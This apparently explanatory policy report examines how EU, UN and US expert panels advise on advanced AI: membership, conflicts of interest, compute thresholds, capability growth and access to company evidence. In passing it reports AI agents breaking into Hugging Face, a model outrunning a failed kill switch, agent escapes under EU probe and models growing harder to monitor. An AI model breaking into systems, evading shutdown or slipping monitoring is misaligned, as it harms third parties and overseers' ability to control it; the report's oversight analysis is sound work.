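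The UN's description of its panel mentions no right to obtain information from companies. The panel's members have to work from published research, what companies choose to reveal, and their own experience. This is a problem mainly for the most advanced models, because the effects of AI on jobs or schools, and most of the panel's other subjects, can be studied in public. Companies may know about a dangerous ability in such a model months before outsiders do. The EU panel might learn of it sooner, but confidentiality rules could stop it from telling governments elsewhere.

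The UN panel's report will probably matter most to governments with few AI specialists. Officials in Brussels can call on a panel of 60, while a small ministry in a poorer country may have nobody who can judge a company's claims. The UN panel cannot answer that ministry's questions about a particular product, but it can provide an evidence summary that was not written by any single company or powerful government.

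### The panels side by side

| | EU scientific panel | EU Advisory Forum | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 independent experts | 174, including companies and campaigners | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Who appoints them | European Commission, after a public call | European Commission | UN General Assembly |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Two years | Three years |
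| Access to company information | Three members per task, if a third of the panel backs the request and the AI Office agrees | Whatever its members choose to share | No right to demand it |
| Power | Can send an alert, which the AI Office must process within two weeks of receiving it complete | Advice to the Commission and the Board | Reports that inform governments without prescribing policy |
| Output by late November 2026 | Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, with no published opinion or alert | Rules of procedure and first discussions | Preliminary report |

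## Can a standing panel keep up with advanced AI?

Under the AI Act, officials presume that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is capable enough to pose a systemic risk. That threshold stays the same while companies learn to train better models with less computing. The EU's scientific panel could tell officials when the threshold no longer identifies the right models, but only if its members can work faster than the technology changes, and the panel's first year raises doubts that they can.

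### What 260 days amounts to

Applications for the panel closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission named the members on 1 June 2026, about eight and a half months later.

One measure of how much AI changed in that time is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR estimates. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at roughly four months.

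At a doubling time of four months, time horizons grew a little more than fourfold in the eight and a half months the Commission took to choose its experts. Over a two-year term they would double six times, or grow 64-fold. If the best model could do an hour's work when a member joined, the best model at the end of the term could do 64 hours' work, or eight working days.

The result depends heavily on the trend one picks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, but about seven months for the whole period from 2019 to 2025:

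| Doubling time | Growth in 260 days | Growth in a two-year term |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 7.6-fold | About 300-fold |
| 4 months | 4.4-fold | 64-fold |
| 7 months | 2.3-fold | 11-fold |

The measure itself is also open to doubt. METR tests mainly software tasks, and a model that gets much better at programming may improve far less at law or biology. In May 2026 METR also warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Nobody can therefore confirm that the strongest models have kept to the four-month trend since then.

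Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds steadier progress. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the score rose about 10 points during the EU's 260-day delay and would rise about 28 over a two-year term. Points on an index don't translate into multiples, so this doesn't contradict METR, but it doesn't support the idea that AI in general becomes 64 times better in two years. Neither METR's figure nor the index measures danger. Models seem to have improved considerably during the delay, but it seems unwise to base any rule on the figure of 64.

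The delay also caused a problem that doesn't depend on any trend. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the AI Office gained the power to enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during that year. The panel did not exist for the first ten months.

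### What a fixed threshold overlooks

The compute threshold also goes out of date. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If better training methods accounted for the whole fall, a company in 2026 could use 10<sup>24</sup> operations to match a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> in 2024, the year the EU adopted the Act. Officials would no longer presume that the new model posed a systemic risk, although it would be as capable as the old one.

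That is the extreme case, because part of the fall probably comes from cheaper chips, which don't change the number of operations. If methods and chips contributed equally, the new model would need about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is still below the threshold.

The threshold can also cover too many models. Ho and colleagues point out that the previous year's frontier models soon become outdated and widely available. Such a model may still be above the threshold, and the AI Office would then spend time on it that it could have spent on a more capable one.

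Training is also only part of what makes a model dangerous. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), in the Portuguese business newspaper ECO, reports that two OpenAI models produced more than 700 autonomous agents that together broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The training count would have been the same if OpenAI had run a single agent.

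Finally, officials have to know how much computing went into training a model. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from three advocacy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about computing and test results. They want stricter enforcement in general, but they have a point here. A company just over the threshold has a reason to choose a low estimate, and what to include is disputable when it trains a model in stages or uses one model to write training data for another.

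The Act allows for some of this. Article 51 lets the European Commission amend the threshold without reopening the law, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as equivalent to one above it. Both options require someone to notice that the threshold is wrong and explain by how much. The Commission recruited for that skill when it set up the panel.

A panel could go about it in four steps:

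1. Members record how models just above 10<sup>25</sup> operations performed on a set of tests when the EU adopted the Act.
2. Each year they look for the model that matches that performance with the least training.
3. They estimate how much of the difference comes from better methods and how much from shortcuts such as training on the test questions.
4. If the gap is large, they advise the Commission to lower the number, or to keep it and designate the particular models that slip under it.

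Even on the fastest estimate, the threshold would drift by a factor of about three in a year, so a yearly review would be enough. Time horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in a year. The comparison is rough because the two quantities measure different things, but it suggests that a panel has more time to correct a threshold than to describe the latest model.

### The case that panels are too slow

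Ho and colleagues wrote the best-known version of the argument about pace when they considered an intergovernmental commission on advanced AI, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The recent IPCC assessment they cite had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. There was much less research to assess on the risks of advanced AI, and states would have political reasons to dispute the results. Ho and colleagues concluded that the pace of change might call for something more nimble, such as "less institutionalized and politically authoritative scientific advisory panels".

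This is an argument for lighter panels, not for doing without them, and Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, who helped write it, now sit on the EU panel. But that panel is only partly what they described. Governments don't approve its text line by line, as they do with key IPCC documents, but its quotas, votes and rules on documents are still formal, partly because an alert can have legal consequences for a company. A looser group could speak sooner, but the Commission would have a weaker basis for acting on what it said.

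Ho and colleagues similarly write that international standard setting is slow, and that an organisation that sets AI standards may need to work with faster expert bodies. The aviation standard for machine learning is still a draft after seven years, which supports their point about slowness.

The EU panel's record so far also supports the critics. On 23 November 2026, its members were still scoping their first work, 175 days after their appointment and 435 days after applications closed. On the four-month doubling trend, time horizons grew about twelvefold in those 435 days. The AI Office's staff moved much faster. According to the dates Mondaq gives, they sent their first formal requests to companies 27 days after receiving their powers and 41 days before the panel's special meeting in October.

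AI incidents can unfold faster than a committee can respond. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the month's news, reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September and the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. By comparison, the AI Office has two weeks to process an alert.

Even officials who follow AI full-time often learn of incidents late. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents to the AI Office but that it lacked an overall picture. ECO reports her saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. A part-time adviser who depends on those officials for information will usually find out even later.

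### How quickly a panel can work

The UN's panel shows that much of the EU's delay was avoidable. Its members began their terms 170 days after the General Assembly created it and published their preliminary report 139 days later, a total of 309 days. The Commission took 350 days just to go from opening its call for applications to naming the members.

The UN panel had an easier job in some ways. Its report summarised evidence and couldn't lead to action against a company, so nobody had to arrange access to confidential files. It also had a fixed deadline, set by the governments' meeting in Geneva. The deadline probably explains part of the panel's speed, much as a company's application sets the timetable for an FDA committee.

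Working quickly also had drawbacks. The report is preliminary, and its findings on the strongest models' abilities may have needed revision within months, since time horizons would have roughly doubled during the 139 days if they followed the four-month trend. The thematic briefs that the United Nations has promised should help, because a brief on one subject, such as how well companies contain their agents, needs fewer authors and less negotiation than a survey of seven fields. The UN has not said how often the briefs will appear, and short updates are easy to neglect once work on the full report begins.

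The EU panel has also done one piece of work quickly. On 6 November, four weeks after the special meeting, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions to which panel members had contributed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which relies on unnamed sources, dates the approach to October, which would make the panel's work faster still. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The panel had discussed monitoring in October, so that question may well have come from its members.

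Four weeks is respectable for advisers with other jobs, and it suggests that the slowest part of a standing panel is setting it up. A regulator can avoid repeating that delay by renewing members in stages. The EU lost ten months of advice, but the 260 days left the experts' knowledge less out of date than the growth figures imply. Most members work in universities or research organisations, and they kept following the field while the Commission read their applications.

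### Tests wear out too

Methods for testing AI models can go out of date within months. This weakens one argument for standing panels, that members should advise on how to test models and leave the newest model to others because methods change more slowly than models. METR published its revised set of tasks in January 2026, and by May the strongest model had reached the limit of what they could measure. A panel that had recommended those tasks as the official test would have had to start again within four months.

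Companies also respond to tests. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that benchmarks steer research and investment, and distort what they were meant to track once developers optimise for them. The compute threshold could have the same problem, because a company could plan a training run to stop just short of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

One way to improve tests is to keep the questions secret. Dave and colleagues simulated this with six imaginary AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, funders and 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. Secrecy narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few. The researchers present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, so it is weak evidence of how real companies would behave. It does suggest that even a sensible rule like this needs checking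 test by test.

A panel should therefore avoid endorsing particular tests for long periods. Its advice will last longer if it covers how officials should choose and replace tests: who may see the questions, whether evaluators should switch off a model's safeguards, how close to the maximum a model can score before a test stops being informative, and what result should count as a warning. EASA's scientific committee gave such advice when it persuaded the agency that a person need not monitor every decision an AI system makes. That advice did not depend on which system an aircraft maker would build.

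### Who should do what

The main test for each task is how long the answer stays useful and how soon officials need it.

A standing panel is well suited to reviewing the compute threshold. The number changes gradually over the years, the evidence is mostly public, and the same people can compare one year's estimate with the last. Members can also debate whether officials should worry more about missing a dangerous model or burdening a harmless one, which a formula cannot settle. Advice on whether to designate a model just under the threshold is more urgent, but a small team drawn from the panel could give it in a few weeks.

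Formal investigations also move slowly enough for outside advisers to contribute. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, although a spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts some research activities, so a case might depend on whether the companies properly assessed the risks of their internal testing. Specialists could help judge what a careful company would have foreseen, and they would have months to do so.

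Full-time evaluators should test each new model, because models arrive too often for part-time advisers and the work needs computing power, secure access and people who can repeat a test the next day. The Act also requires companies with very capable models to use outside experts for testing, as Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about what those experts should know and how independent they should be. The panel could advise on the standard for these experts and review a sample of their results. The AI Office would still need its own staff to check the companies' claims, including the number of training operations, because the panel cannot review a threshold if nobody has verified which models cross it.

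During an incident, people must act within hours, and usually only the company's engineers can stop a runaway model. Over the following days, officials have to decide whether other companies are running the same risk and whether to demand that they suspend similar tests. A panel of 60 that votes by majority is the wrong body for this work, but a handful of its members could do it if the AI Office had agreed in advance who was on call, what they could read and who would pay them. The group would be assembled for a specific task from people the Commission had already vetted, which would avoid another 260-day search.

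An advisory panel cannot replace a permanent body for some tasks. On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio, called for an international organisation to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that Virkkunen had said four days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. She may be right about the EU's legal powers, but she also said she learned about incidents from the press, which is a good argument for the registry. Keeping a registry is daily clerical and technical work. A standing panel would be most useful afterwards, reviewing a year of entries to identify recurring failures.

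| Task | Time available | Best suited |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold | A year | Standing panel |
| Rules for choosing and retiring tests | Months | Standing panel |
| Deciding whether a model under the threshold is equivalent | Weeks | Small team from the panel |
| Judging a company's risk assessment in an investigation | Months | Small team from the panel |
| Testing new models and verifying computing claims | Days to weeks, repeatedly | Staff and outside evaluators |
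| Recording incidents | Continuous | Staff |
| Advising during an incident | Hours to days | Emergency group, vetted in advance |

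## Which rules on membership, conflicts, access and response would work for AI panels?

Practices from medicines, aviation and finance depend on conditions that advanced AI may not meet. A recusal rule, for example, works only if enough experts remain after those with conflicts step aside. AI differs from the older fields in that a few developers hold most of the knowledge, and many outside experts have worked for them or taken their money. It also has no agreed test of safety, and companies can usually release a model without first giving a regulator any evidence.

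### How AI differs from the older fields

Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. She adds that most researchers capable of evaluating the leading models work for the companies that build them. The first figure covers all private owners, so the leading developers' share is smaller. Drug companies also know more than anyone else about their products, but hospital doctors run many of the trials and see the patients. University researchers can use an AI model once it is on sale, but they rarely learn how the company trained it or how it behaved in internal tests.

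The same companies also pay for much of the outside research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies both control the data and are a major source of funding, whereas in most large scientific problems the industry facing regulation does not control the data. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, which supported work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. A regulator may want to consult a researcher with such a grant about OpenAI's safeguards.

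Nobody seems to have counted how many potential panel members have ties of this kind. The closest evidence comes from another field. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examined 227 papers whose authors had declared no competing interests, and found that 42% had industry ties that the authors could have disclosed. Past collaboration was the most common tie, followed by funding, and employment was fairly rare. Companies such as Meta and Google work in both social media and AI, so a similar pattern in AI research would not be surprising. If it exists, a rule covering only employment would miss most ties.

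Drug committees usually judge a trial by an outcome that the company and the regulator agreed on in advance, although the dispute over aducanumab showed that they can disagree about which outcome counts. AI evaluators have fewer agreed measures. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, keeping the questions secret made some scores more misleading, and the choice of tests determined which ones. They concluded that no neutral set of tests exists. Cybersecurity may be a partial exception. An article at Just Security, a website on law and security policy, argues that a US executive order of June 2026 sets up a government benchmark that can measure when a model becomes dangerous in that field. The benchmarking process is classified, so outside advisers would probably need security clearance to use it.

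The same order requires companies to hand over little. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* puts that access at up to 30 days. The EU can demand documents from a company but does not make it wait for approval.

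This is the easiest of the four differences to change, because lawmakers created the drug dossier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts that the United States began requiring drug companies to get approval before selling a medicine only after a 1937 product containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. In aviation, by contrast, industry leaders campaigned for the 1926 law that made some certification compulsory, because they thought aircraft would not succeed commercially without federal safety standards.

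### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

Most published proposals to borrow from these fields are about the power to approve a product, and only indirectly about the panels that advise on it. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval regulation for the most advanced models deserves serious consideration. It accepts that this would be difficult for an agency and lists several steps governments should take first. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) takes a different lesson from each field: aviation authorities do not accept a manufacturer's word, drug regulators keep watching for harm after approval, and companies cannot audit their own accounts. It considers drug monitoring the best guide for tracking AI's effects on human development, which may take years to appear.

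The idea came close to becoming American policy in May 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that companies should release AI models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). Mike Posner of New York University had made a similar proposal. About two weeks later, the White House invited company executives to a signing ceremony, but President Trump postponed it the same day, telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it" (Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026)). The order he signed on 2 June made the review voluntary. An article in Just Security calls this a missed opportunity, though its author works for Posner.

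The objections to an FDA for AI are serious. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* reports that the FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. It cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. A cautious regulator may wait too long because officials who approve a harmful product face public anger, while the victims of a delay are hard to identify. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, predicts that compulsory vetting would add little security and significantly harm innovation and competition. The Cato Institute (2026) worries that officials would use this power to punish companies they dislike.

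The argument about delay applies much more to a regulator with a veto than to an advisory panel like the EU's, which can't hold up a release. Lyons's point about competition does matter for panels, because members may favour the kinds of tests that large companies already run. The Cato Institute's worry also applies, given how the US government replaced its vaccine advisers in 2025, but that is a reason to protect advisers from politicians. A president would find it harder to punish a company if independent experts had already published their view of its model.

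Hatheway objects that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. A panel on advanced AI therefore needs to advise an official who can act on its findings. The EU's panel does this, but the UN's does not.

### A core, borrowed specialists and staggered terms

The FDA's panels combine a small core with temporary members, which requires a supply of specialists, staff who can recruit them, and officials who know what expertise is missing. In AI, the supply is limited because many specialists work for developers. The EU instead appointed 60 people at once, and the Commission picks teams of three from them.

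An advantage of fixed membership is that the European Commission has already checked everybody on the panel. But its regulation provides for new experts only when a member leaves, so the panel can't add someone for a single question. If it had to advise on AI companions for teenagers and had no child psychologist, it could invite one to a hearing but not give them a vote.

Fixing this would take little effort, because the Commission already keeps a reserve list of good candidates who did not get a seat. The list stays valid for the panel's whole term, and candidates must update their declarations of interests before they go on it. The Commission could amend the regulation so that one or two of them could join for a particular task, including people from outside computer science. *Studying People to Study AI* criticises existing AI safety fellowships as insular, and *The Watchtower Imperative*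 makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a programme of outside security testing that includes no clinical or child-development experts.

A much smaller core would make voting and discussion easier. The EU would find it hard to adopt one because its rules require at least one national from each of 30 countries. A country that appointed its own AI panel would not face that requirement, and could start with 12 to 15 people and a longer list of specialists on call.

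Staggered terms prevent a panel from losing all its experience on one day. They require a regular supply of candidates, which AI has, and a regulator that runs a selection every year. All the members of the EU's panel began their two-year terms together. The European Commission's call for applications partly offsets this by letting members stay until a successor arrives. In 2028 the Commission could also renew half of the members and replace the rest without a change in the law. Fully staggered terms would probably require an amendment, because the regulation applies the term to the panel as a whole.

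Staggered terms do not help when an official can dismiss every member. Protection from removal depends on the law and the courts, so AI panels could adopt it as easily as panels in other fields. An American panel that an agency set up on its own authority would be especially vulnerable. According to Bloomberg Government, the Trump administration had formally ended about 15% of federal advisory committees by the end of September 2025. Congress could create an AI panel by statute, list the grounds for removing members, and set a deadline for filling empty seats.

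The European Commission's call for applications allows it to dismiss panel members who can no longer contribute "effectively". This is the vaguest ground for dismissal in the call, and the Commission should drop it or at least have to give written reasons for using it. Stronger protection against dismissal can also keep bad members in place, but two-year terms would limit the damage.

### Which ties should count?

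Recusal works well in medicines partly because each question concerns a particular drug. A cancer specialist who consults for one company can sit out a meeting on its product and attend the next one. The EMA also excludes experts with a current interest in a rival drug for the same condition.

If the EU copied the EMA's rule exactly for an AI panel, a member with a grant from Google could not advise on any leading model. General-purpose models compete with one another in almost everything, so an expert with a stake in one developer has a stake in a competitor of every other developer.

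According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the October 2024 draft of the EU's rules would have required experts to have no conflicts of interest. The final version requires only independence from AI providers. The change was probably wise, because the original condition could have excluded many of the people who understand the models. But it leaves most of the difficult decisions until after appointment, when Commission staff can exclude a member from particular meetings, from drafting an opinion, or from a discussion or vote.

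An AI panel could base these decisions on the strength of each tie:

- **Current jobs, personal contracts and shares.** Members with any of these should take no part in questions about particular models, whichever company they are linked to.
- **Research money paid to a member's university.** Members should sit out questions about the company that pays for their own work, but not questions about its rivals.
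- **Past jobs.** Members should not advise on a former employer's models for three years, the cooling-off period that the EMA uses.

The last rule would keep some well-informed members out of discussions. Five of the 11 people who wrote the 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. One of the five, Miles Brundage, was then at OpenAI and now sits on the EU panel. A three-year cooling-off period could have kept him out of discussions of OpenAI's models for at least part of his term, although few members are likely to know more about how the company works. The panel could still hear from such a person as a witness, who would put their knowledge on record but have no vote.

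Both the EU and the FDA rely heavily on what people declare, and the social media study suggests that declarations are often incomplete. The Commission's privacy notice for applicants states that AI Office staff may check publicly available information, such as publications, for possible conflicts, but FDA staff generally don't check outside sources. If the Commission makes these checks, it should be able to find fellowships and joint papers that a candidate forgot to list.

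The EU posts members' declarations of interest, but the regulation does not require it to disclose which members it excluded from a discussion, or why it let a member with a conflict take part. The FDA, by contrast, publishes its reasons when it grants a waiver for a financial conflict. The Commission could post a short notice with each opinion, naming the members it excluded and explaining any exceptions.

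These notices would be more useful if they explained how the advice might benefit a member. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda written partly under the conflict rules of the research organisation RAND, is a good model. Its disclosure statement identifies the recommendations that could expand the market for the security testing sold by Irregular, a company whose researchers helped design the study. It does the same for another company, Watertight AI. Readers can then take the advice seriously while examining those recommendations with extra care.

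The statement also shows that companies other than developers have an interest in what a panel recommends. A panel that recommends more outside testing creates work for testers, some of whom may be its own members. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founders include METR and RAND, published minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Dave and colleagues note that these conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal, and that the EU's AI Office has endorsed key provisions. The EU panel could apply the same conditions to any member who tests models commercially.

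### Where companies should sit

An AI panel needs to hear from companies, because their engineers know things that nobody else does. The FDA's solution is to have one non-voting industry member, but this depends on finding someone who can speak for the whole industry and whose company has no direct stake in the question. Such a person is hard to find for general-purpose models. A company that publishes its models for anyone to download has different interests from one that sells access to them, and both compete with the company under discussion.

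Panels would do better to invite companies to speak on particular questions. The developer could present its case and answer questions, and a competitor or an independent tester could then respond. The EU panel can already do this through hearings, and it could publish the names of companies that refuse an invitation. AI Office staff would need to check the developer's claims beforehand, as FDA reviewers do for drug committees, because members might otherwise side with whoever gives the best-prepared presentation.

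Companies can also have a separate body, such as the EU's Advisory Forum. The regulator need only keep the two bodies' roles distinct and let them talk to each other. This arrangement suits AI well, and the EU has shown that it is possible. The American alternative of one committee dominated by industry is less promising. In January 2026 a House of Representatives committee approved a bill to create a panel at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made up entirely of company executives and professional advisers. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that it "excludes the very people the SEC is tasked with protecting".

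The Innovation Advisory Committee of the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, held its first meeting on 20 August 2026. Cooley's *CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026) describes a meeting of industry representatives on crypto assets, AI and prediction markets. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, announced in his opening remarks that he would have staff propose crypto rules if Congress did not pass a pending bill. He had therefore chosen his course on crypto before the committee's discussion, though he may well have learned something from it.

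### One question under three sets of rules

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A panel of 60 has to decide whether a new model needs stricter safeguards. Twenty members have ties to the developer or a rival: 12 lead university groups with research funding from one of the companies, five own shares, and three left a company job in the past two years. None is a current employee or contractor, because the EU would not allow that.

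Suppose that the 40 members without ties favour stricter safeguards by 28 to 12, and the 20 with ties oppose them by 14 to 6. The second split is a guess. Research on FDA votes found that members with ties to a single sponsor tended to favour it, but a member with a stake in a rival might oppose it.

| Rules | Who votes | For and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA-style recusal, with two waivers | 42 members | 28 to 14 | Advice in favour of stricter safeguards |
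| EU alert, nobody excluded | 60 members | 34 to 26 | The panel sends the alert |
| EU alert, all 20 excluded | 40 members | 28 to 12 | No alert, because it needs 31 votes |
| CFTC-style committee | 40 company leaders and 20 others | 24 to 36 | Advice against stricter safeguards |

Under FDA-style rules, most of the 20 would step aside. The agency might grant waivers to two whose knowledge of cyberattacks nobody else could supply, and both happen to vote against. GAO notes that the FDA can choose whether to look for replacements, so it could also bring in temporary members. The vote is advisory and requires no fixed number of supporters. The public would learn the reasons for the two waivers if the ties were financial, but not if the FDA had treated the ties as problems of appearance.

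Under the EU's rules, an alert apparently needs 31 votes however many members are allowed to vote, so a member who sits out has the same effect as one who votes no. Excluding all the members with ties removes 14 opponents and six supporters, and the alert fails even though 28 of the remaining 40 members (70%) support it. The request for company documents has a similar problem, because the 20 supporters it needs would have to come from the same 40 members.

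As part of the panel's secretariat, the AI Office would also help decide who could vote on an alert addressed to itself. This could look bad even if its staff acted in good faith. A strict but sincere decision about which grants count as conflicts of interest could exclude enough members to defeat the alert.

The panel can add detail in its own rules of procedure, but it probably can't lower a minimum that the regulation sets. The Commission could amend the regulation to count only members entitled to vote, with at least 30 taking part. It could also let people on the reserve list replace members who sit out a vote. If 20 replacements voted in the same proportions as the members without ties, the result would be 42 to 18, and the alert would pass. The regulation sets no voting threshold for an ordinary opinion requested by the AI Office, so the problem doesn't arise there.

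The CFTC-style committee has different members, since a chairman who wants to hear from industry would not choose the same 60 people. In the example, the 20 outsiders split in the same proportions as the members without ties, but 30 of the 40 company leaders vote no because they expect the safeguards to apply to them next. Nobody steps aside, since the company leaders are there to speak for their companies. The regulator would learn a good deal about what the safeguards would cost, but the vote would mainly reflect how many companies the chairman had invited.

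### Getting the evidence

Drug panels depend on compulsory access to company data more than on any other practice, and it is also the practice AI panels most lack. Such access requires a legal duty to disclose, secure handling, and staff who can check the files. The EU's panel can get documents only through the AI Office, and the American order relies on companies' consent.

The most useful change would be a standard file that companies submit when they release a model above the EU's threshold. It could list the computing used in training, the dangerous abilities the company tested for, the results before and after it added safeguards, and the tests it started but did not finish. Without the last item, companies might report only the tests that went well. AI Office staff would write their own assessment of the file, so panel members would start with two accounts of the same evidence, as FDA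 advisers do.

This would not require approval before release, so it largely avoids the objection about delay. It would still take up companies' time, which would burden small developers more than large ones, but few small companies can afford to train models above the threshold.

Until such a duty exists, the AI Office could give the panel's teams the documents it already collects. Nonprofit organisations might help the panel learn how people use AI. *Studying People to Study AI* suggests that they could act as neutral intermediaries, arranging for academics to study company data under independent ethical supervision. That would suit research on AI companions or persuasion, but companies could still refuse to share the data or stop sharing it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests models, has the same weakness because, as Hatheway points out, it works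 through voluntary agreements with developers.

### Questions, replies and meetings

A vote on a written question helps only if evidence can answer the question. Drug committees can vote on whether a trial showed that a drug works. An AI panel asked "Does this model need stricter safeguards?" would be voting on three questions at once: what the model can do, whether the existing safeguards hold, and how much risk is acceptable. A member who thinks the safeguards rarely fail might vote either way, depending on how much risk they consider acceptable.

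An AI panel should vote on the questions that evidence can settle. For instance, it could vote on whether the company's tests were good enough to detect serious help from the model with a cyberattack, and whether outside testers got round the safeguards. Officials would then decide how much risk to accept. The wording of the questions should be public before the meeting, and a small group of members should be able to propose changes to it. Where the experts disagree about what a test measures, a vote count would hide the most useful information, so the panel should publish the reasons on each side.

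A rule that regulators must reply publicly to advice is easier to adopt for AI panels, because it does not depend on an agreed test or on access to secret files. It needs only a duty to answer and a deadline. In the EU, the Commission could require the AI Office to give the panel its reasons when it closes an alert, and to publish a version without trade secrets or dangerous details within, say, 90 days.

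Rules that require meetings need a trigger that officials can verify and can't avoid. American drug law calls for a meeting on each new active ingredient, but the FDA can skip it if it explains why. AI has no equally clear trigger, since companies update their models all the time and may sell very different versions under one name. Possible triggers include a model trained with several times more computing than any the panel has examined, a serious incident, and a result above a set level on a government cybersecurity test. Each would depend on reliable reporting by companies, which officials don't yet have.

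The EU panel can partly make up for this because its members may start work without a request. The Commission should pay them for this work, at least when the panel votes to take up a subject.

### Could a panel entrench the wrong people?

Good rules can still produce a narrow panel. The EU's call for applications requires a "proven scientific impact" on AI research or on the study of its effects. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that AI papers funded by the largest technology companies are cited more and are more insular. In the social media study, research with industry connections had about twice the impact of independent work. A selection committee that judged impact by citations would tend to choose people with industry ties, even if it then screened them carefully for conflicts. It could reduce this effect by reading a few papers from each candidate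 instead.

A joint university and company post is easy to spot. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), on research into language technology, argues that such a post creates a conflict of interest by definition, whether or not the researcher acts on it. A shared outlook is much harder to detect, and a declaration form will not reveal it. Researchers who trained in the same few groups may all worry about losing control of AI and pay little attention to discrimination, or the reverse, even if none of them owns shares in an AI company.

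A panel under pressure to present a unanimous view may also present one school of thought's opinion as settled knowledge, especially where there is little research. Regular turnover of members helps, as do seats for people from other disciplines and a right to publish dissenting opinions. The EU's regulation calls in general terms for members from several disciplines, but it guarantees neither turnover nor a right to publish dissent. The panel could add that right to its own rules of procedure if the secretariat agreed.
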